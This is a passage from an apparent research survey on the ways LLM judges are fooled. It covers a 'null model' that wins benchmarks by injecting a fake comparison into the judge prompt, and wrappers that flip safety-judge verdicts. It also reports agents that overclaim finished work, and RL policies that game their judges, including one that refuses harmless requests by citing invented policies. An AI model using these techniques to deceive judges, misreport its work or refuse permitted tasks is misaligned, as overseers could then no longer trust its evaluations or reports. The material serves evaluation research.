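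The null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after adjustment for answer length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with 82.6 for the best verified model, and 9.55 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.96.

Text containing only self-praise or a request to win scored below 1% on AlpacaEval. The successful text imitated the layout of the judge prompt. It closed the field meant for the answer, then presented a fake task with two blank answers. The judge compared these instead of the real answers and, since they were identical, chose the one it read first. Zheng and colleagues arranged the labels so that the null model won in either order. This handwritten text won 59.5% of comparisons before the length adjustment and 76.8% after it, because the adjustment, meant to stop models from winning with long answers, favoured a very short one.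 Adding a prefix found by random search raised the adjusted figure to 86.5%. The search used instructions from another public dataset, so the null model never had access to the benchmark's questions.

GPT-4 Turbo therefore failed to identify where the candidate's answer ended, as in a prompt injection, rather than preferring an empty answer to a good one in the ordinary sense. The handwritten text won less than 3% of comparisons when the judge was Llama 3 8B or 70B, perhaps because those models were worse at following instructions. After a search for text that worked on them, the null model won about 95% of comparisons with each as judge.

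The benchmarks remained available after the result. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), a GitHub request, the study's first author asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to list the null model. A maintainer replied that he would normally refuse such an entry but accepted it as a warning, provided its name included "adversarial". Work on AlpacaEval has since slowed. OpenTrain's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page that tracks research code, listed the last change as 358 days old on 2 August 2026. People can still run the benchmark with the judge that the null model fooled, since EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, lists the same version of GPT-4 Turbo as the default.

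SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes a second version of Arena-Hard-Auto with 500 new difficult prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The benchmark can also adjust scores for length and style, although the null model won mainly by forging the comparison. Arena-Hard has no human labels, and Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, has said that Arena-Hard results do not represent results on its human-voted leaderboard.

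### The same reply in a different wrapper

A restyled answer is harder to study than an empty one, because rewriting an answer may also change what it says. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by adding fixed text before or after a reply and leaving the reply unchanged. The judges in this study decide whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is safe. Researchers use such judges to measure how well models resist misuse, and companies use some of them as filters.

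Zhou and colleagues used 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Six of the nine wrappers made a harmful reply sound responsible, and three made a refusal sound dangerous. The eight judges included a simple keyword matcher and GPT-4o-mini under two grading prompts. A wrapper's flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that changed when it was added. Each judge's noise floor is the rate at which it changed its verdict on identical text.

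Most judges rarely changed their verdicts, but two had clear weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" when a token refusal and a claim to be speaking hypothetically were added before an unchanged harmful reply, compared with a noise floor of 0.5%. The same wrapper changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter for unsafe content, changed 12.3% of its verdicts when the reply was presented as material for a university course. Nearly all of those errors recurred on three separate readings, so asking again would not have helped. The rate of changed verdicts for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another purpose-built filter, never exceeded its noise floor.

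The two most effective wrappers add a claim as well as a tone, which arguably changes the message. Zhou and colleagues therefore report separately on wrappers that contain only commentary, such as a disclaimer or a show of ethical reflection. These changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, which is several times the noise floor but far below the main results. Some wrappers made judges stricter. A disclaimer led Claude to catch ten harmful replies it had missed and caused no errors in the other direction.

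Changing the grading prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. The general prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is still unsafe. The shorter prompt that replaced it had instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable content.

To check that the flips were real errors, two people labelled 145 items, including 100 flips, and confirmed 90 of the flips. The benchmark had wrongly labelled the other ten as refusals, although they contained harmful content. About half of the flips in this check came from the keyword matcher, so the 90% figure is less informative about language models. But the labellers confirmed all 44 cases in which a wrapper had made a harmful reply pass as safe. One labeller was also a study author, and the other labelled only 40 of the items.

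### When attack success measures the judge

Researchers who test a chat model's safety training usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained harmful content. A judge normally decides whether each attack succeeded. A false positive here is a failed attack that the judge counts as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the Canadian institute Mila, compares such verdicts with human labels. The researchers argue that developers validate safety judges on answers unlike those that attacks produce. An attack can distort the model's output, each model has its own style, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. People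 then labelled 6,642 of the outputs that a judge called StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, using a five-point scale from open refusal to full compliance. In a spot check of 90 labelling assignments, the researchers agreed with the label on harmfulness 95% of the time.

They then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, and found average accuracy only slightly better than chance. Results depended on the combination of attack and model. On answers to undisguised requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem, since the AUC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Neither did using a panel, because the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong on some requests.

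The "coin flip" of the title describes these screened outputs. The researchers left out everything StrongREJECT had marked as harmless, including a great many plain refusals that almost any judge would classify correctly, so accuracy across all outputs would be higher. But an attack success rate is built from the outputs a judge flags. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently because it swapped two percentages.)

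Repeated attempts make the problem worse. One of the five attacks, best-of-N, varies a request at random up to 10,000 times, and a single flagged output counts as success. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless output with probability f, and its errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

If the judge's false-positive rate f is 0.1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and above 99.9% after 10,000. Real errors are not independent, because outputs for one request resemble each other, but an attack can still appear to improve just because the judge has more chances to be wrong.

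*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough, since precision varies from request to request. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request, to make it more likely that at least one is really harmful.

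A judge's errors can also make an attack look weaker than it is. A judge with GPT-4o-mini's weakness may record a successful attack as a failure if the model opens its harmful reply with a superficial refusal.

### Agreement with people on ordinary answers

Developers commonly validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of typical answers. Zhao and colleagues did this with 500 genuine answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which five of the authors had graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.88 and Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.80, so a developer choosing between them on this evidence would have picked the larger model, even though it accepted five times as many empty answers. Multi-sub RM and GPT-4o had almost the same agreement, 0.91 and 0.90, but their average false-positive rates were 1.1% and 14.6%.

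The judges behind the leaderboards had also passed a test of agreement with human raters. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge matched the majority human preference 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than an individual person did.

High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't predict how a judge will treat answers chosen to fool it. Almost every answer in an ordinary sample is a real attempt at the question, so a judge can score well without being able to detect a missing answer. An attacker or a policy in training can supply the kind of answer that the sample left out. For safety judges, Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers grade the replies they are evaluating both with and without the wrappers, and publish the flip rate beside the safety score.

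## Can a persuasive account of bad work win a good verdict?

Judges of agents usually read both the finished work and what the actor wrote about it, such as its reasoning before each action or its closing report. Unlike a prompt injection, which gives the judge instructions, a misleading account offers reasons, confidence or claims of success, which the judge takes as evidence that the work is good.

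Actors write misleading accounts even when nobody is attacking the judge. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. They compared each final report with a record of what the agent had read. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

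### Rewriting the reasoning but not the actions

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much the agent's account alone can change a verdict. The researchers collected records of 800 attempts at web tasks, such as booking a hotel. Each record contained screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote only the reasoning. This didn't change whether an attempt had succeeded, so the rewrite gave a judge no good reason to accept a failed attempt.

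Two of the five kinds of rewrite changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or slow and careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming website faults that had not occurred, or redefining the task to fit what the agent had done.

The nine judges were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Pixtral-12B and two Qwen models, all from 2024 or 2025. With the original reasoning, their false-positive rates ranged from 6.4% for o4-mini to 41.9% for Pixtral.

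Invented progress had the largest effect. It raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%, and GPT-4o accepted 41.8% of the failures it had previously rejected. A confident style added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding reasoning had the least effect. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90%, is relative to the starting rate, not in percentage points. Relative figures can make a small change look large, as in one test where o4-mini's false-positive rate rose by 117% but only 7.5 points.

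When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, made-up claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 points, so misreading the images doesn't fully explain these errors.

GPT-5 supplied the success labels for 500 of the 800 attempts, and one person checked its labels on only 50 tasks. Some labels may be wrong, so the exact rates are less certain. But wrong labels can't explain why judges became more favourable when only the reasoning changed.

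### A claim that the log contradicts

In one task, the user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The log shows that the agent clicked 31 March as the check-in date, although its original reasoning at that step was that it needed to select 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the wrong date and marked the attempt as a failure.

According to the rewritten reasoning, the agent had selected 30 March and the website had confirmed it. Gemini now marked the attempt as a success, although the click on 31 March was still in the log. To catch the false claim, a judge has to find that click and compare its date with the claimed one. The original reasoning made this easier because it included the agent's intention, which didn't match the click.

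A judge can't settle every such dispute from the log alone. In another task, the user asked for cruises through the Suez Canal and their durations. The agent found none and stopped. The rewritten reasoning described this as a thorough search that had ruled out any such cruises on the site, and Gemini changed its verdict to success. Because the rewrite had changed what counted as success, the judge needed to check the result against the user's request as well as the log.

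### Warnings and more computation

The researchers also tried a judge prompt that warned against trusting the agent's reasoning and required a verdict based on actions and screenshots. When the reasoning contained invented progress, the warning cut the rise in GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 27 points to 18. For o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the rise fell from 7.5 points to 3, and for Pixtral it fell only from 36 to 32. Having the judge first list the task's requirements helped less consistently.

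More computation helped somewhat. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 reduced the rise for GPT-4o from about 93% to 84%. These must be relative figures, since a rate that starts at 29% can't rise by 93 percentage points, so the larger vote probably lowered the rate by less than 3 points. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 reduced its rise from roughly 36% to 22%.

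The defences also made judges reject more good work. Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, lowered the true-positive rate by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that these defences mostly make a judge stricter and do little to help it tell real progress from invented progress.

### Rhetoric added to wrong mathematics

Persuasion should be easiest to ignore in mathematics, where a solution's tone has no bearing on its correctness. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six test sets. They added persuasive sentences to the solutions and had 14 judges score them from 0 to 5. The table covers the four judges in the main comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models, which gives 24 combinations of judge and test set for each persuasion technique.

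| Technique | What the added text appeals to | Combinations in which the score rose | Average rise in those combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The writer's effort, which deserves something in return | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | The judge's supposed approval of similar work | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | The judge's role as a logical and accurate model | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | A supposed check by an expert | 18 | 2.49% |
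| Flattery | The judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Supposed agreement among most people | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | The writer's difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

The effects were small. The largest rise among these four judges was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19. Any increase, however slight, counted as a success. The judges' ordinary errors were a bigger problem, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions average scores of 3.9 to 4.4 without any added rhetoric. However, the judges were also instructed to give credit for clarity and completeness.

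Some judges were hard to persuade, and a few techniques lowered scores instead of raising them. When a solution claimed majority support, GPT-4o lowered its scores by 2.6% to 6.5% on all six test sets, although appeals to reciprocity raised its scores on five of the six. GPT-4o mini raised its scores in only about a quarter of the 42 combinations of technique and test set, and it lowered them on every set for appeals to authority and majority. Llama 3.3 70B's scores changed little on most sets. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B raised its average score by 52.9% on 40 competition problems when the text claimed an expert's approval. However, larger models were not reliably harder to persuade.

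Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 14B choose between two solutions. Adding an appeal to consistency to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, so in this test the appeal mainly affected close calls.

Telling the judge to ignore persuasion made some techniques less effective but not others. Asking it to reason in writing tended to make it easier to persuade, because it repeated the persuasive claims in its justification.

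### Plain explanations work about as well

A plain explanation can mislead a judge about as much as a deliberately persuasive one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on questions about images. They kept each answer fixed and added a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers on average. With any of the three, they accepted 70% to 71%. Arguments that used more rhetoric were no more effective.

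Plain justifications also raised the average true-positive rate, from 76.7% to 87.4%. Because the judges became more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, discrimination barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.17. Generic text with no specifics about the answer made them slightly stricter, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, two of the newer judges, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But explanations misled GPT-5.6 Luna on a second set of images. The main set had only 96 wrong answers, so results for individual models are less certain than the averages.

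### Should a judge ignore the account?

The simplest way to stop an account from misleading a judge is to remove it, but this also removes honest accounts, which can explain what an action was for and show where the actor went wrong. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) measured both the harm and the benefit of showing judges a model's reasoning in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Judges then assessed each answer with and without its reasoning. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

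| Judge | False-positive rate, without → with reasoning | True-positive rate, without → with reasoning | Discrimination, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

The reasoning badly misled Qwen3-8B, while DeepSeek-V3.1 used it to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly became stricter. Its overall agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but only because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected more answers of both kinds, right and wrong. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

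Removing the agent's account also fails if the judge can't interpret what remains. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a refund or booking when the database showed otherwise. Confident closing language made judges more likely to believe the task was complete, whether or not it was. Yet none of the five judges exceeded an AUC of 0.65 under any prompt, including one that removed all the agent's prose and left only the user's requests and the tool outputs.

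A judge can instead use the account to decide where to look. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge reads an agent's reasoning and actions to find the important steps, then bases its score on the screenshots from those steps. The judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks. A program that inspected the application's final state did better, agreeing on 113, partly because the screenshots didn't always show the decisive evidence.

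### Which claims can the judge check?

A judge can often check a claim about an action or a result against a record. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in an email that it had attached the employee handbook. The tool call contained no attachment, and the judge caught the discrepancy.

The record must also cover the same thing the report describes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from real programming sessions. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check belonged to an older version of the software. Another passed a start-up test with a simulated client and assured the user that the program would start normally, but the program hung on the user's next attempt. A judge that looked only for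 a passing check would have accepted both reports.

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of 435 sampled reports. They then built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the work. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims. The same model caught 59.7%, with a larger share of false alarms, when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report. Both methods had access to the record, so access alone didn't ensure a careful check. The team that labelled the claims also designed the detector, so the labels and the detector may share some errors.

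*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) proposes preparing the evidence for a reviewer in advance, as a graph that links each of an agent's claims to the actions, files and checks that support it. But the record may be incomplete. In an earlier part of their study, Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the surviving records didn't show what state the work was in. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that when evidence is missing, the judge should gather it itself, for example by running the code or querying a database.

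When there is no such evidence, withholding the claim from the judge may work better than warning the judge about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which code comments made false safety claims, some citing invented tool reports. Separating the code from comments the judge couldn't verify protected the judge better than telling it to distrust them. The same review also mentions a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so the danger probably varies with the model and the wording.

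## What does a model learn when a separate judge supplies its reward?

Reinforcement learning can produce empty answers, forged verdicts and misleading explanations even when nobody is attacking the judge. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the training algorithm reinforces it just as it would a correct one. The policy then writes that kind of answer more often and earns more reward for it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

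judge's score = true reward + bias + noise.

In these terms, judge hacking means that training raises the bias instead of the true reward.

### Why one accepted answer can count for so much

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the policy's other answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly GRPO reinforces that answer.

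Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the judge gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer has an advantage of

(1 − q) ÷ √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

On a hard problem, the judge might accept only one of eight answers, so q is 0.125 and an accepted answer's advantage is 2.47. On an easy problem it might accept five, so q is 0.625 and the advantage is 0.72. A wrong answer that fools the judge therefore has more than three times as much influence on the hard problem, where it is the only answer accepted. Without division by the standard deviation, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.375, which is a smaller difference. If the judge accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

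### Which flaw the policy finds first

A judge can have many flaws, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which of them a policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a faulty answer only if the policy sometimes writes it. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate on it.

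A pattern's expected number of rewards per training step is its exposure (how often the policy produces it times how often the judge accepts it) multiplied by the number of responses in the step. With 256 responses a step, a pattern that the policy produces 1.2% of the time appears in about three of them. If the judge accepts it 63% of the time, it earns 256 × 0.012 × 0.63, or about 1.9 rewards a step. A second pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.4% of responses earns about 0.9. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

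Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on mathematics problems. Each of seven judges compared the model's answers with the correct ones, while a hidden rule-based check recorded which answers were right. The study covered 14 patterns, including lone punctuation marks, random characters, bare claims of correctness and the solution openers that Zhao and colleagues had used.

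Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 ordinary responses matched one of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues seeded them by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers and replaced about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. In three control runs without seeding, the policy exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps. Because the patterns were seeded, the experiment can show which available flaw training will amplify, but not how often such flaws appear in ordinary training.

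A pattern counted as exploited if, in two consecutive checks, wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points as a share of all test outputs. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by the policy's rate of producing it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest production rate in 2. In five runs, it ranked first on neither.

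Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded before training. In six of them, the researchers seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and chose the pairs so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different patterns. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one pattern, as a developer's might after a flaw is discovered, and exposure was right in three. Blocking the pattern that had won an earlier run delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy switched to another pattern.

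Problem difficulty affected exploitation roughly as expected from the formula. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, but an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems. The two sets also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

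High accuracy on ordinary answers did little to protect a judge from exploitation. R1-Distill-Verifier was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet it accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the earlier model. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Newer judges also differ widely: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

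Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because training then changes the policy. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, the average reward is high, and a different exploit can become more common only if the judge accepts it even more often. In six runs, a pattern with a higher false-positive rate became established after the first exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy and a fixed list of patterns, so a larger policy might find an exploit that no such list contains.

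### Fluent mistakes and the judge's skill

Without any seeding, a policy can fool a reference-free judge with ordinary-looking mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using fixed judges. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy got all three numbers right but added them to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the solution. In a sample of 220 wrong answers that had fooled a judge, 127 first went wrong in the plan, for example by missing a step, and 54 in the arithmetic. These answers were generally shorter than the wrong ones that the judge rejected, so the policy wasn't winning by writing more.

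The study measures how deeply training has fooled a judge with

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − starting rate) ÷ (1 − starting rate).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy. The accepted and correct shares are for the same 200 test problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
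|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |

Judges with a higher AUC were generally harder to fool, and within each family training fooled the larger judge less deeply. But size alone is a poor predictor, because the fooled fractions for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

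A control experiment replaced the judge's reward with one based on the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy, which suggests that the judges had kept it from improving. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. However, its accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges and did not collapse when the reward was based on correct answers.

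The speed of reward hacking may depend on how capable the judge is relative to the policy, or on the judge's own capability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge was weaker than the policy, and reward rose while accuracy fell. This happened faster when the judge was made weaker still. The result fits both explanations, because weakening the judge reduces its own capability and also puts it further behind the policy.

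To separate the two, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compared pairings in which they pointed in opposite directions. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. If relative capability set the pace, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. Another comparison between two pairings gave a result in the same direction.

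These comparisons count against the relative view, but the 12 pairings together can't settle the question. The study calculates a judge's advantage from its AUC and the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the advantage and the AUC tend to rise and fall together, and the study couldn't rule out that the two correlate equally with depth, or with speed. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. The results therefore provide little evidence about a judge clearly less capable than the model it trains, which is the case that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* was designed to study.

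### Rubrics and stronger judges

For open-ended work, developers often give the judge a rubric with many criteria and reward the policy for each one it meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and scientific questions. The weaker of their two judges was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and the stronger was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the judges' verdicts but supplied no reward.

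Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Under the weaker judge, medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

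On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The weaker judge's own scores kept rising during the decline, so they did not reveal it.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit even though the answer met only some of them. In about 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the same general topic in place of the specific point. A policy can exploit all three by mentioning many relevant things without getting any of them quite right.

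Using a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, didn't solve every problem. After training, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The training judge applied the rubric more or less correctly, but the rubric rewarded answers for including good material and gave too little weight to what else they contained.

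*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar method to detect hacking. It tracks whether the gap grows during training between the training judge's score and that of a stronger judge from another model family. The method can miss an exploit that fools both judges.

### A reasoning judge as the source of reward

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found such an exploit. They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to agree with it. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests.

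Policies learned to exploit judges that didn't reason, which is a familiar failure. With judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the policies' training rewards rose close to the maximum while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Giving a 14B judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b improved its agreement with that model, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

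The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to work much better. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. But when the researchers read the answers of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B judge, they found it was refusing harmless requests. The model claimed that the request broke a platform policy, invented a policy prohibiting exactly that request, marked the response as finished, and added an assessment praising the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. In one published example, gpt-oss-120b repeated the invented policy in its own reasoning and gave the top score to a refusal to write a short essay.

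The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its answers included invented requirements that they already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and mark the other answer down for missing them.

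The original judge prompt already included rules and markers meant to stop such answers, because the researchers had seen similar behaviour in early tests. They then added warnings about this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

How the judge learned to reason also mattered. The successful judges were first trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning. A 4B judge trained only by reinforcement learning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well on ordinary answers, scoring 85.1 on a 100-point scale compared with 85.9. But policies trained with it fooled only that judge and scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Imitating the larger model's reasoning may have given the successful judges some of its weaknesses, so that an exploit found against a small judge also worked on the large one. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation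 directly. The other two policies also did worse than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard. Still, the results show that training a weak policy with a small judge can produce an attack that works on much larger models, and that a rising score from a stronger judge doesn't prove that a policy's answers have improved.

### What carries over to new questions

A policy could only memorise the wrong answers its judge accepts, or it could learn something that also changes its answers to other questions. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs on short factual questions. The policy earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one the judge rejected, and 0.5 for admitting that it didn't know.

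A grader's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. In one test, the grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary formula with no pattern for the policy to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised the mistakes one by one. On new questions, the grader accepted only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

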